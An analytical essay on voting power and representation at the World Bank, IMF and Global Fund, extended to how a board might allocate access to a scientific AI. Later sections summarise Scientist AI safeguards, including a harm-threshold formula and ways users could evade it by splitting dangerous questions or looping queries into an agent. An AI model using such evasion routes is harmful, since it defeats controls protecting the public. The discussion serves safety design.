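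Countries form constituencies voluntarily, so the World Bank's Board cannot rearrange them on its own. When directors discussed changing the 25 constituencies during the latest shareholding review, the Development Committee noted that the countries concerned would have to lead any change. A large country can join whichever constituency offers it the best terms, but Haiti has so few votes that it has much less to bargain with.

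### When the countries disagree

The IMF and World Bank treaties require a director to cast all of a constituency's votes as a unit. If the members disagree, the director decides how to cast them.

According to Dreher and colleagues, Ethiopia had 0.03% of the votes at the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the World Bank that lends to companies, and shared a Ugandan director with 21 other countries. Together they had 1.31%. If the director supported a loan that Ethiopia opposed, Ethiopia's votes would still count in favour of it.

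A dissenting government can ask its director to tell the Board about its objection, or to abstain. It can also look for another constituency at the next election, but until then it cannot move its votes. At the Global Environment Facility, by contrast, a Council member may cast each country's vote separately, so Ethiopia's objection would count as a vote against.

Voting as a unit also helps small countries. Nobody needs to negotiate with a government that has 0.03% of the votes, but a director with 1.31% may be worth persuading, especially if other directors from the region take the same position.

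A Global Fund constituency has a single vote, so it cannot split it either. The coin-toss model used earlier for the boards gives a rough idea of what this costs each country. In a constituency of 22 that decides by simple majority, a proposal needs 12 votes. One country's vote changes the result if exactly 11 of the other 21 vote yes, which happens in

352,716 / 2,097,152 = 16.8%

of voting patterns. A country with its own seat always decides how that seat votes. Sharing with 21 others therefore leaves a country with about a sixth of the formal influence, and not one twenty-second as one might expect, because the others are often almost evenly divided.

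The actual loss is probably larger, because the country whose official holds the seat hears the arguments first and can shape the constituency's statement, while the other 21 have to hope their concerns fit into it.

### The IMF's 25th chair

Until November 2024, two IMF directors represented about 45 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The IMF then added a 25th chair to its Executive Board, which gave the region a third director and lowered the average number of countries per director from about 23 to about 15.

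The region gained no votes, since three directors now cast the votes that two cast before. But each director has fewer governments to consult and fewer loan programmes to follow, and three can speak for the region in a debate. The change needed 85% of the votes, so the United States must have supported it. A new chair was probably easier to accept than a shift in quotas because no other country lost votes.

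The World Bank created its third chair for sub-Saharan Africa in 2010, and its latest review did not add a fourth. The IMF lets its largest constituencies appoint a second alternate director, which the World Bank's treaty does not allow.

### Africa's case for another Global Fund seat

The Global Fund's two African constituencies have asked for at least one more voting seat. Their support office, the African Constituency Bureau, says one seat serves 22 countries and the other 24. It says these countries receive more than 70% of the Fund's money and have 70% of the world's people living with HIV and 96% of malaria cases. Its statement on the July 2026 Board meeting put Africa's share of the money at more than three-quarters (African Constituency Bureau, 2026).

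Nalugala, Kakoma and colleagues (2025), in *It is time to increase Africa's governmental representation on the governing board*, compare the two constituencies' 10% of the Board's votes with their share of money and deaths:

| Disease | Share of Global Fund allocations | Share of deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 81% | 95% |
| HIV | 76% | 60% |
| Tuberculosis | 39% | 33% |

On these figures, Africa's claim is strongest for malaria and weakest for tuberculosis. South East Asia has more tuberculosis than any other region, so moving a seat from it to Africa would correct Africa's underrepresentation but leave South East Asia underrepresented.

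The African Constituency Bureau also argues that one person cannot properly represent such different countries. When the Board discusses how to buy medicines, the same person has to speak for both South Africa and South Sudan. South Africa has about seven million people living with HIV and wants to manufacture more of its own medicines. South Sudan has a population of about 11 million and almost no pharmaceutical industry. Only UN agencies have managed its Global Fund grants, and its priority is to build institutions that the Fund will trust with the money.

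Nalugala and colleagues add that the two constituencies contain three-quarters of what the Fund calls challenging operating environments, where programmes are unusually hard to run. They expect another African seat to improve programmes as well as fairness, and cite research in which programmes did better when governments had more control over them. This research makes the claim plausible, but controlling a national programme is different from sharing one of three African seats on the Board. For example, only 57% of the money allocated to the two constituencies for 2023–2025 goes through public financial systems, and a new seat would change this only if the Board then changed its policies.

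The constituencies have tried at least twice to get a seat. In 2014 other Board members asked them for more evidence, and the discussion soon ended. Between October 2023 and July 2024 they raised the idea again outside formal meetings, but it never reached the Board's agenda. Many members did not want to reopen discussion of the Board's composition shortly before a fundraising round. Donors and civil-society members also worried about the Board's "balance" and suggested that the African constituencies should make better use of the seats they had.

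Other critics say that African civil-society groups already represent the continent, or that the Eastern Mediterranean seat does because it includes North Africa. The African Constituency Bureau replies that a charity cannot make laws or budgets for a country, and that North Africa has different health problems. Both replies seem fair, although charities may know more than a ministry about patients the government neglects.

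The argument that Africa needs a better voice rather than more seats is harder to dismiss, but Nalugala and colleagues are right that Africa could have both. Lieve Fransen, a co-author of their article and former vice-chair of the Board, defended asking for a single seat. "Incremental change matters in governance bodies," Fransen said in a release from Wits University (2025), which coordinated the larger report behind the article. An earlier version of the request was for two seats, according to Essie's *How to improve Global Fund governance*.

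### What a new seat would do to the two blocs

The Global Fund counts each bloc's votes separately, so an eleventh implementer seat would not help implementers outvote donors. Four of the ten donors could still block any ordinary proposal, so the concern about balance is partly mistaken.

The extra seat would matter more when the Board chooses an Executive Director. If the blocs repeatedly fail to agree, a majority of the whole Board can eventually choose one. Eleven implementers on a board of 21 could then choose a candidate without any donor's support. Donors would have good reason to ask for another seat of their own or a change in the procedure.

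A new seat also affects how many allies the African members need and how easily the Board can decide. Two-thirds of a bloc of ten, rounded up, is seven votes, and two-thirds of a bloc of 11 or 12 is eight.

| Change | African seats in the implementer bloc | Allies needed to block | Board's power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 2 | 2.95% |
| One seat moves to Africa from another implementer | 3 of 10 | 1 | 2.95% |
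| Two seats move to Africa from other implementers | 4 of 10 | none | 2.95% |
| One new seat for implementers only | 3 of 11 | 1 | 1.95% |
| One new seat in each bloc | 3 of 11 | 1 | 1.28% |
| Two new seats in each bloc | 4 of 12 | 1 | 3.76% |

With one more seat, the African members would need only one ally to block a proposal. If the Board grew, a second additional seat would not increase their blocking power, but it would reduce the average number of countries per seat from 15 to between 11 and 12.

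Adding one seat to each bloc, the obvious compromise, would make decisions harder to pass, because eight votes out of 11 is a higher proportion than seven out of 10. Adding two would make them slightly easier to pass. The Board could avoid the problem by keeping the threshold at seven votes in a bloc of 11, but the three African members would then need two allies to block a decision, as the current two do.

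Nalugala and colleagues suspect that donors want to keep control of the money and that charities have an interest in who receives it. Both may be true. But a charity may also object simply because it fears losing its seat to an African government, and adding seats would remove that reason.

### Time, staff and turnover

Preparation for a Global Fund Board meeting usually begins six to eight weeks beforehand, when the three committees meet, according to the GFAN (2025) guide for observers. The papers, usually 20 to 30 documents and presentations, arrive gradually after that. In the last days before the meeting, delegations circulate short statements of their positions.

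A Board member who represents 22 countries has to get the Board's papers to all their governments, collect their answers, find a position they can all accept and look for allies.

*Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives* (Witter, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) examines these problems at the Global Fund, Gavi and a related World Bank fund. It draws on 271 documents and the views of 335 people in 66 countries, collected through interviews, meetings and a survey. Participants said that board members often serve short terms while the staff stay, so the staff know much more. Boards that meet for a few hours every six months also cannot supervise a large organisation closely, leaving senior managers with considerable power.

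Participants also noticed that poorer countries may send a minister, whereas donors send officials from their aid agencies. The minister ranks higher, but the official probably has more time to read the board papers and may have worked on the same fund for years.

This evidence mainly shows how people see the boards. Witter and colleagues collected it in 2023, and only 57 of the participants were classed as working for governments, a category separate from donor agencies. But some of the complaints are easy to check. In April 2024, Pierre Somse, Samuel Roger Kamba and other representatives of donor and African governments wrote to the chairs of three health funds about closer cooperation. Four people signed *Establishment of joint committee working group* (2024) as African members or alternates on the Global Fund's Board, and three of them described themselves as former officials, from Kenya,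 Malawi and Guinea-Bissau.

Keeping officials on the Board after they left office preserved their experience and may well have been the best choice. But former officials cannot tell their old ministries to spend a week on the Board's papers, or promise that their governments will carry out what they agreed to.

### Language and the talks before the meeting

English is the Global Fund's working language. The Eastern Europe and Central Asia (EECA) Constituency strongly recommends that its members speak it fluently, which narrows the choice of representatives in a region where many health officials work in Russian. In *Where representation matters, we should stand!*, Nyobe (2025) describes language barriers on the Global Fund's ethics committee and calls for access in more languages. The Fund has paid to translate Board and committee documents, but translations arrive later than the originals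 and don't help with informal conversations.

The charities and communities on the Global Fund's Board meet before Board meetings, separately and together, to decide what they want, then visit donors and implementing governments to seek support. According to GFAN, delegations sometimes agree on amendments or draft an entirely new decision at this stage, so a delegation that waits for the formal meeting may find that the others have already settled the text.

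Donors have an advantage in these talks because many of their officials live near the funds' offices in Geneva and Washington. Participants in the study by Witter and colleagues said that representatives of poorer countries ran into staff and donors less often, and several felt unable to speak openly in board meetings.

Witter and colleagues found, though, that donors coordinate poorly because each answers to its own taxpayers and has its own priorities. Their power comes more from being able to withdraw money than from acting together. The staff also have influence because they write most of the papers and so help decide which options the Board considers.

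### What extra support has achieved

The Global Fund's *Constituency Funding Policy* (2016) offered each of the ten implementer constituencies a baseline of up to $100,000, with more for those that were large, widely dispersed or multilingual. Constituencies could spend the money on meetings, translation, research and staff, but not on paying Board members. The Fund expected the scheme to cost $1.2 million a year in 2017–2019, an average of $120,000 per constituency. For a group of 22 countries, that is about $5,500 per country each year.

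The Fund paid separately for three people from each constituency to attend Board meetings. This makes attendance possible, but it does not give a constituency the staff that a donor ministry has.

The two African constituencies have had more organised help since the African Constituency Bureau was created, which Nalugala and colleagues date to 2012. The bureau analyses proposals, coordinates the constituencies' positions and lobbies for those positions. At the July 2026 meeting, the two constituencies took joint positions on risk, efficiency and the purchase of medicines. The Board approved a way for countries to buy medicines through the Fund with their own money and opened it to eligible regional purchasing groups. African members welcomed this, but the bureau's own account is not enough to establish how much its work affected the result.

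The World Bank's research analysts for constituencies of 20 or more countries began as a pilot, and the Development Committee says the pilot's evaluation was very positive. That is encouraging, but it does not show whether the analysts' work changed any decision.

These results are modest, but employing a few analysts is inexpensive. It costs far less than the time governments have spent arguing about votes, and nobody has to give up a seat.

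### Whether a seat brings more money

Kaja and Werker (2010), in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance*, compared lending to developing countries with and without a representative on the World Bank's Board. Countries on the Board could expect to receive more than twice as much from the IBRD, the Bank's main lending arm. The average difference was $60 million, and it grew when demand for loans was high, especially for countries in the most influential seats.

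Kaja and Werker think informal rules and habits explain this better than votes do. The Board rarely rejects a loan, and directors who meet several times a week have reasons to be considerate of each other's countries. Kaja and Werker found no significant effect on money from IDA, the Bank's fund for the poorest countries.

Later research suggests that IDA also favoured Board members, giving them larger commitments than other countries before 1989, but that this advantage then disappeared. Over the same period, IDA came to rely more on staff ratings of each country's policies when it divided its money, and Board members did not appear to receive better ratings. Other things also changed at the end of the Cold War, but the result holds after allowing for fixed differences between countries. The greater reliance on ratings is a plausible explanation, because a director can argue for a project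 more easily than for a different number in a formula.

Dreher and colleagues looked at more than 3,000 loan projects that the IFC approved between 1995 and 2015, leaving out countries that always had a director. In a typical year, 39% of countries with a national serving as director received at least one project, compared with 31% of countries without one. The shares of countries with a company that received a loan were 58% and 29%, respectively.

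Comparing countries with and without seats could mislead, because countries that get seats tend to be larger and richer. Dreher and colleagues therefore compared each country with itself at other times and allowed for changes in income, growth, investment and aid. Gaining a seat raised a country's chance of a loan by about a fifth. Its chances were not significantly higher just before it joined or just after it left, which makes it less likely that a period of rapid growth explains both the seat and the loans.

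They also examined pairs of countries, one where a project took place and another where the company was based:

| Which countries had a director | Chance of a joint project in a given year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.03% |
| One | 0.16% |
| Both | 0.59% |
| Both will soon, but do not yet | 0.49% |
| Both did until recently | 0.19% |

A seat probably does raise the chance of a project, but by much less than the first three rows suggest, where the chance is twenty times as high with two seats. The chance was already 0.49% before the countries served together, so most of that difference must have other causes. The chance did fall sharply after they left, which suggests that the seats had some effect.

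### Fair influence or favouritism

Some of the extra lending may reflect better proposals rather than favouritism. A director learns how the Bank works and can warn a ministry at home that its proposal has a weakness. If so, the countries on the Board may get about the right amount and the others too little. IBRD loans also have to be repaid, so a larger loan is less obviously a favour than a larger grant.

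However, the pattern fits favouritism better. Dreher and colleagues count a country as represented only if the director is one of its own nationals. If seats worked as they should, Ethiopia would benefit from a Ugandan director about as much as Uganda does. A country's need for loans is also unlikely to rise when its official joins the Board and fall when that official leaves. The bonus Kaja and Werker found was largest when many countries wanted loans, which is when extra money for one is most likely to mean less for another.

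Rotation spreads this advantage among the countries that share a seat, but it also replaces representatives just as they become experienced. The EECA Constituency tries to limit the advantage by forbidding delegates to use Board meetings to promote their own countries' proposals. An allocation formula limits it more, because it leaves fewer individual decisions for a director to influence.

Allocating money by formula still leaves room for influence. Once IDA's ratings began to determine how much countries received, donors took more interest in what the ratings measured and pressed to include their own concerns, such as the environment, military spending and the role of private business. As with the Global Fund's formula, poorer countries need a say when the board writes the criteria.

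### Whether representation makes a board more acceptable

One reason to give countries seats is that people may accept a board's decisions more readily if they think it represents them. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) tested ideas like this in an experiment with nationally representative samples totalling about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States.

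Dellmuth and colleagues ran an experiment on the IMF, the UN Security Council and the UN climate convention. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to groups that received different information about an institution. They distinguished the institution's procedures from its performance, and divided each into democratic, technocratic and fair qualities. Random assignment matters because in an ordinary survey, people who already like the IMF may also say its procedures are fair.

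Both an institution's procedures and its performance affected whether people regarded it as legitimate. This supports Scharpf's view that input and output are separate sources of legitimacy.

In Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, all six qualities affected confidence in the IMF, only the democratic qualities of procedure and performance affected confidence in the Security Council, and none affected confidence in the climate convention. The researchers suggest that people may trust the climate convention because they support its purpose, while the IMF's aims are more controversial. If that is right, a fund that buys vaccines might gain less public confidence from a fairer board than a lender that demands spending cuts would.

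Dellmuth and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed findings. One found that organisations lose legitimacy when they give powerful states special rights, such as a veto. Another found that people judge the IMF and the World Bank mainly by how they think these institutions affect their own country's economy.

Leaders in government and elsewhere may judge an organisation differently from the public, and their views probably matter more to whether a country cooperates. In a survey of elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States, those more satisfied with an organisation's democracy, effectiveness and fairness tended to regard it as more legitimate. General goodwill towards the organisation could explain both answers, since the survey was not an experiment.

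Neither sample included a low-income country. The Philippines, South Africa and Brazil are LMICs, but they have more money, larger civil services and more influence abroad than Malawi or South Sudan. A citizen of a country that depends on the Global Fund for its HIV drugs might care more about results than votes, or might resent the dependence and care more about votes.

The 2025 study by Witter and colleagues covers poorer countries more fully, with regional consultations and case studies in Pakistan, Senegal and South Africa. It did not measure legitimacy, but many participants doubted that formal membership of a board gave recipient governments real power over its decisions. One participant, who had stopped attending board meetings, complained that they had become "politics and corridor speak". Seats may impress people who only hear about them, but they seem much less impressive to people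 who have watched a board at work and think it makes its decisions elsewhere.

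## How allocating a scientific AI differs from allocating money

The Global Fund, Gavi and the two banks distribute money or goods bought with it, whereas a body allocating a scientific AI would distribute answers to questions. Answers are easier to share than grants, but some answers are dangerous, and whoever runs the computers can stop supplying answers.

### What exists and what remains a proposal

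*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed design for a scientific AI, called Scientist AI, which has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system would keep no memory between questions, so two people who asked the same thing would get the same answer. It could also suggest which experiments would best decide between competing theories. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data.

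*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the design more precise. A predictor gives the probability that a statement is true, such as "this compound stops the malaria parasite from growing". Separate software then releases or withholds that probability. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden aims of its own. It sets requirements for the essential step of separating facts in the training data from things people merely claimed, but does not supply a finished method for it. The proof does not cover deliberate misuse by people.

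No finished Scientist AI exists yet. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist behind the idea, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build one. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and they will first be used to check the actions of other AI systems for danger. Scientific research would come later, although LawZero (2025) mentioned it and drug discovery when announcing a grant from the Gates Foundation.

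In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the project (LawZero, 2026). The money will help set up a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). If the system works, an organisation that depends on two rich governments will probably control it at first.

Scientists already use general-purpose models that companies sell, and these models can also act on a user's behalf. An allocation body could begin by sharing out access to one of them, and most of the differences below would still apply.

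### One country's answer can help the others

When Malawi spends a grant, Ghana cannot spend the same money. But if Malawi asks a scientific AI which compounds might work against drug-resistant malaria and the allocation body publishes the answer, Ghana can use it without asking again, so the choice of questions may matter more than which countries ask them.

Suppose the computers have time for one long question. One country asks where to drill for water on its territory, and the answer is worth 10 units to that country alone. Another asks about malaria, and the answer is worth 3 units to each of 20 countries. A body that gave each country a turn might choose either question, but one that added up every country's benefit would choose malaria, by 60 units to 10. Countries that share a disease would have reason to agree on a question instead of competing for a turn, which is seldom true of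 countries seeking grants.

This works only if the answer becomes public. If a company or ministry can keep an answer to itself, perhaps to patent a drug, others cannot use it. Rules on publication would therefore affect poorer countries as much as rules on access. A body that ignored publication could share out questions evenly while most of the benefit went to a few countries.

Even published answers help some countries more than others. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the obstacles to benefiting from AI go well beyond access. A list of promising compounds is most useful to a country with laboratories, hospitals that can run trials, and factories. Countries without these would need money to follow up on the list, so a scientific AI would add to the work of the existing funds rather than replace it.

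Computing time would still be scarce. In both designs, the predictor can give a quick estimate or spend longer working through possible explanations to give a more reliable estimate. An allocation body could therefore ration the quality of answers as well as their number. Two countries might look equal because each gets 50 answers a year, even though one receives long investigations and the other quick estimates.

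A scientific AI should also express more uncertainty where it has less evidence. If most medical data come from rich countries, it may give a vaguer answer to a question about Lassa fever, a disease of West Africa, than to one about heart disease. Giving developing countries more votes on access would not change that, but giving them a say in which data to collect might.

### When refusing an answer is a safety decision

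A bad Global Fund grant wastes money and may fail the patients it was meant to reach, but if a body allocating a scientific AI releases a dangerous answer, people could die in countries that had nothing to do with the question. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that someone could in effect turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to build a new weapon, trying its suggestion, reporting what happened and asking again. They call for technical safeguards, security measures and laws to prevent this.

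Each refusal also takes something away from the country that asked. The 2026 design makes the decision with a formula. For a harmful event that people have defined in advance, the software compares two probabilities:

rise in risk = logit(chance of harm if released) − logit(chance of harm if withheld)

Here logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. If the rise reaches a set limit, the software withholds the answer.

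People have to choose both which event counts as harmful and where to set the limit. Bengio and colleagues call defining harm a very difficult normative question and do not try to settle it. These choices could matter more for an allocation body than any vote on a single request.

The formula is not neutral either. Suppose the limit is 0.5. An answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to two in a million produces a rise of 0.69, so the software withholds it. An answer that raises the chance from 10% to 11% produces a rise of 0.11, so the software releases it, even though it adds ten thousand times as much to the probability of harm. Members who live where a harm is already common might want a different measure, although there is a good case for reacting strongly when a very rare catastrophe becomes twice as likely.

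Small risks can also add up. Suppose the limit for each answer is 0.01 and the software releases a hundred answers that each add 0.009. If the effects accumulate, the total rise is 0.9, which multiplies the odds of harm by about two and a half. The 2026 paper therefore sets a separate limit for the whole series of answers.

That second limit makes risky answers scarce. Countries can share an answer, but each risky one uses up part of the total risk the body is willing to accept. If the body accepts requests in the order they arrive, countries with many well-staffed laboratories could use up most of the allowance before others have written their first request.

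Somebody would also have to keep a record of past questions, because the predictor has no memory and a user could split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. The record would show what every country's scientists were working on. Governments may hesitate to give that information to an institution in another country, especially if they suspect that the host country can read it.

The safety argument assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where not answering is also risky need separate analysis. An epidemic is one such case, and poorer countries would probably face epidemics often. Researchers in Nigeria studying Lassa fever might have to ask how the virus enters human cells or survives outside the body, and someone designing a weapon might ask the same questions. If the same limit applies to every laboratory, those that study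 dangerous local diseases will be refused more often than those that study diseases like diabetes.

Giving a laboratory a specialised model could avoid some of these refusals. The 2025 paper suggests using a general Scientist AI to train narrower systems that know only one field. A model limited to crop diseases could do much of what an agriculture ministry needs without a review of each question. It would be less useful to the Nigerian laboratory, because the dangerous knowledge is part of that laboratory's own field.

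### Urgent requests and secret reasons

The existing boards take days or weeks to reach a decision, even by email. A health ministry facing an unknown infection might need an answer the same afternoon. No board of 20 or 30 governments can vote that quickly, especially if its members have to consult the other countries in their constituencies.

The body would have to write its rules in advance and let staff, a few people on call or the software decide urgent requests, much as the Global Fund leaves urgent decisions to its Chair and Vice-Chair. Members would then have most of their influence when the rules were written, as they do with the Fund's allocation formula. A government that ignored the risk limit when members set it might discover only during an outbreak what it had accepted.

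If the staff wrongly refuse to release an answer, the body can still release it after a later review, although people may have died because of the delay. But nobody can take back an answer that the staff wrongly released. Members who fear misuse will therefore want strict rules for urgent cases, while members who expect epidemics will want looser ones, and both positions are reasonable.

Refusals may also be hard to explain. The designers want a Scientist AI to show the reasoning behind its estimates so that people can check it, but when an answer is dangerous, that reasoning may be the dangerous part. If the body told a laboratory that it refused a question because a particular mutation would help a virus spread through the air, it would reveal the information it meant to withhold. Refusing without an explanation also reveals something, since a user could submit many versions of a question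 and see which ones are refused.

Supporters of voting at the Green Climate Fund wanted objectors to explain themselves, but a body allocating a scientific AI could not always require this. A member with a sound worry about weapons and a member protecting its own drug industry could both say that their reasons were secret, and the requesting country could not tell which objection was sound. This would damage the body's "throughput legitimacy", Schmidt's term. Including people from LMICs among the reviewers who see the full reasons might help, but their governments would still have to rely on the reviewers' word.

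### The power to switch access off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic, an American AI company, a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic then disabled both models.

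The government did not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the public learned from Anthropic that the letter cited "national security authorities". *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) links the letter to American concern that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models.

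In late June the government allowed the company to give certain trusted partners access. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Washington had also asked OpenAI, another American company, to release its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, later told a congressional committee that the action against Anthropic had not gone through a review by other agencies and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

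One department had cut off every foreign user, including those in rich allied countries, for almost three weeks without a vote or a published reason. Access became unequal again in the trusted-partner stage, when the US government decided which partners qualified.

If an allocation body had existed and had voted on 15 June, under the Global Fund's voting rule, to let a Kenyan laboratory use Fable 5, the laboratory would still have had to wait for a licence or for the controls to end. The host government can in effect veto an allocation even if it has no seat on the body.

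In the coin-toss model with 20 members and two blocs, one ordinary member can defeat 47.7% of the voting patterns that would otherwise pass, while a host can defeat all of them. If the host is as likely to refuse as to agree, the body's power to act falls from 2.95% to about 1.5%. The Banzhaf index would give the host 9.5% of the power and each ordinary member 4.5%, which greatly understates the difference between them, as it does for the American veto at the IMF.

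The host has more power than a veto would give it, because it may be able to keep using the system after cutting off everyone else. A member that blocks a grant at the Global Fund gets nothing from the blocked money. A host with its own access has less reason to compromise, much like the rich countries in COVAX that could buy vaccines elsewhere.

A board vote would still matter, because most questions about crops or malaria would not alarm a security ministry and the members' decision would normally stand. Cutting off a body that many governments had joined would also do the host more political damage than writing to one company. The United States hosts the IMF and the World Bank, whose treaties protect their property from seizure by any member. A similar treaty could oblige a host to keep the computers running, although a government that believed its security was at stake might break it.

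Keeping copies of the system in several countries would protect users better than a promise from one country. LawZero's links with both Canada and Germany might eventually make this possible. But the licence requirement of June 2026 also covered re-export, meaning transfer from one foreign country to another, so a copy abroad might still have been subject to American law. Each extra copy would also be another target for theft. An LMIC that hosted a copy would gain a form of control that board seats could not give it, but the other members would have to trust its security.

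### LMICs in today's AI bodies

Poorer countries have a clearer place in bodies that discuss AI than in decisions about who may use it. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in an open call for the 40 seats on its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The selection took account of expertise, gender, regional balance, the inclusion of developing countries and nominations from governments. The Secretary-General then proposed the members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

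IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists members from countries including Nigeria, Pakistan, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda, as well as two each from Germany and the United States. The members serve as individual experts, so a Ugandan member may know what Ugandan hospitals need but does not speak for Uganda's government, much as Gavi's independent members do not speak for any government.

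The United States objected that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate and asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved them 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Because each country has one vote, the largest AI power could not stop the others from creating the panel. But the panel's task is to publish an annual assessment of existing research, according to United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. It has no models or computers to share out, so the vote did not take any out of American control.

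The Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all UN members, and scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. It too is a forum for discussion and has no power to allocate.

In 2024 an advisory group convened by the UN Secretary-General found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven rich countries took part in all of them. The panel and the Dialogue respond to this gap by giving the 118 countries a way to be heard, but neither could have restored a laboratory's access in June 2026.

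### What published proposals say about votes

Ho and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as universities, set out four possible international institutions for AI. They say much more about what each would do than about how it would decide:

| Institution | Main task | Who would take part | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on benefits and risks | Broad regional representation in the main bodies, mostly scientists in working groups | Consensus on key documents, as one option |
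| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards and perhaps monitor them | Broad membership for long-term work, smaller groups for urgent risks | None given |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop AI and widen access to it | Governments and companies, possibly without some states | None given |
| AI Safety Project | Research how to make AI safe | Probably a few governments, companies and charities at first, more countries later | None given |

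The Frontier AI Collaborative comes closest to an allocation body. It could pool money from governments, negotiate access with AI companies, set fair prices and help countries use what they receive. Ho and colleagues name Gavi and the Global Fund as models, mainly for these functions. The two offer different models for a board, because the Global Fund gives developing-country governments a much larger share of the votes than Gavi does and lets implementers block proposals on their own.

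Ho and colleagues write that it may be necessary to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or to admit only those that accept certain rules on AI. Access could also serve as a reward for accepting such rules. This seems sensible for a dangerous technology, but it gives great power to whoever judges a state's intentions. An excluded country gains nothing from a generous share of seats for its region. The paper does not say who would judge, or by what majority.

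The Scientist AI papers of 2025 and 2026 are technical designs and do not propose a board, but the later one lists fairly exactly what somebody must decide: which events count as harm, how much risk one answer may add, how much all the answers together may add, and what should happen after a refusal. It has the designers specify the harmful event. Unless governments agree on another arrangement before the system is ready, LawZero's staff and funders may make these choices.

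## Board designs for allocating a scientific AI, compared

No government has set up a body to allocate a scientific AI, so this section compares three hypothetical boards, first on the same four kinds of decision and then on the same four disputes. Two of the boards are invented, with features taken from the Global Fund and Gavi, and the third follows a published proposal. The seat numbers and deadlines are illustrative, and the founders of a real body would probably change many of them.

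### The three boards

The model board has 20 seats in two blocs of ten, and each member has one vote. One bloc is for funders and hosts: governments that host the computers, other governments that pay, private funders and the organisation that runs the AI. The other has seven LMIC governments, each representing a constituency, and three representatives of users such as hospitals, universities and farmers' groups. LICs hold three of those seven government seats.

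The contribution-weighted board takes its vote shares from *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described rough draft by the research organisation Forethought. The paper describes a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States would have 52% of the equity and the votes. Eight other founding members, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany, would have 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep the project's rules, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

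Most decisions on this board need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The founders together have 67% of the votes, just enough to pass anything they agree on, so these rules protect poorer countries less than they seem to. Companies may own equity but not vote, so the American share of the votes cast could be well above 52%. A country also needs more than 1% of the investment to sit on the board. Even if the reserved 10% counted as investment, India's part would be about 0.9% and Malawi's about 0.04%, so neither would qualify without buying more.

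The third board has 21 seats: seven for funders and hosts, seven for LMICs, and seven for independent members. Like Gavi, it counts all votes together.

All three boards leave individual queries to panels of experts, but they differ in how easily members can overrule a panel:

| Decision | Model board | Contribution-weighted board | Board with independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the charter | 7 of 10 in each bloc | Two-thirds of votes and 6 of 9 founders | 14 of 21 |
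| Setting yearly shares | 6 of 10 in each bloc | More than half of votes | 11 of 21 |
| Overturning a panel's approval of an ordinary query | 7 of 10 in each bloc | More than half of votes | 14 of 21 |
| Keeping a safety hold that reviewers want to lift | 7 of 10 in either bloc | More than half of votes | 11 of 21 |

Forethought does not discuss individual queries, so the last two entries in its column extend its rule for ordinary decisions.

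### Four decisions, four defaults

When a board fails to agree, a default rule determines what happens in the meantime. This default can matter as much as the decision threshold, and it should differ between the four kinds of decision.

The charter sets the seats, the voting thresholds and the events that count as harm. A bad amendment can make itself hard to reverse, whereas the board can keep working under the old charter while members debate a change. The model board therefore amends the charter only if seven members of each bloc vote for the change at each of two meetings six months apart. In the coin-toss model, 2.95% of voting patterns would pass an amendment at a single meeting, the same share as at the Global Fund.

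Yearly shares are harder to postpone. They divide the computing time among constituencies, along with the total risk that the body will accept from sensitive answers, and laboratories need to know in January what they can ask. Six votes in each bloc are enough. The number of patterns in which at least six of ten members vote yes is

210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 386

out of 1,024, or 37.7%. Both blocs reach six in (386/1,024)² = 14.2% of patterns, almost five times as often as they both reach seven.

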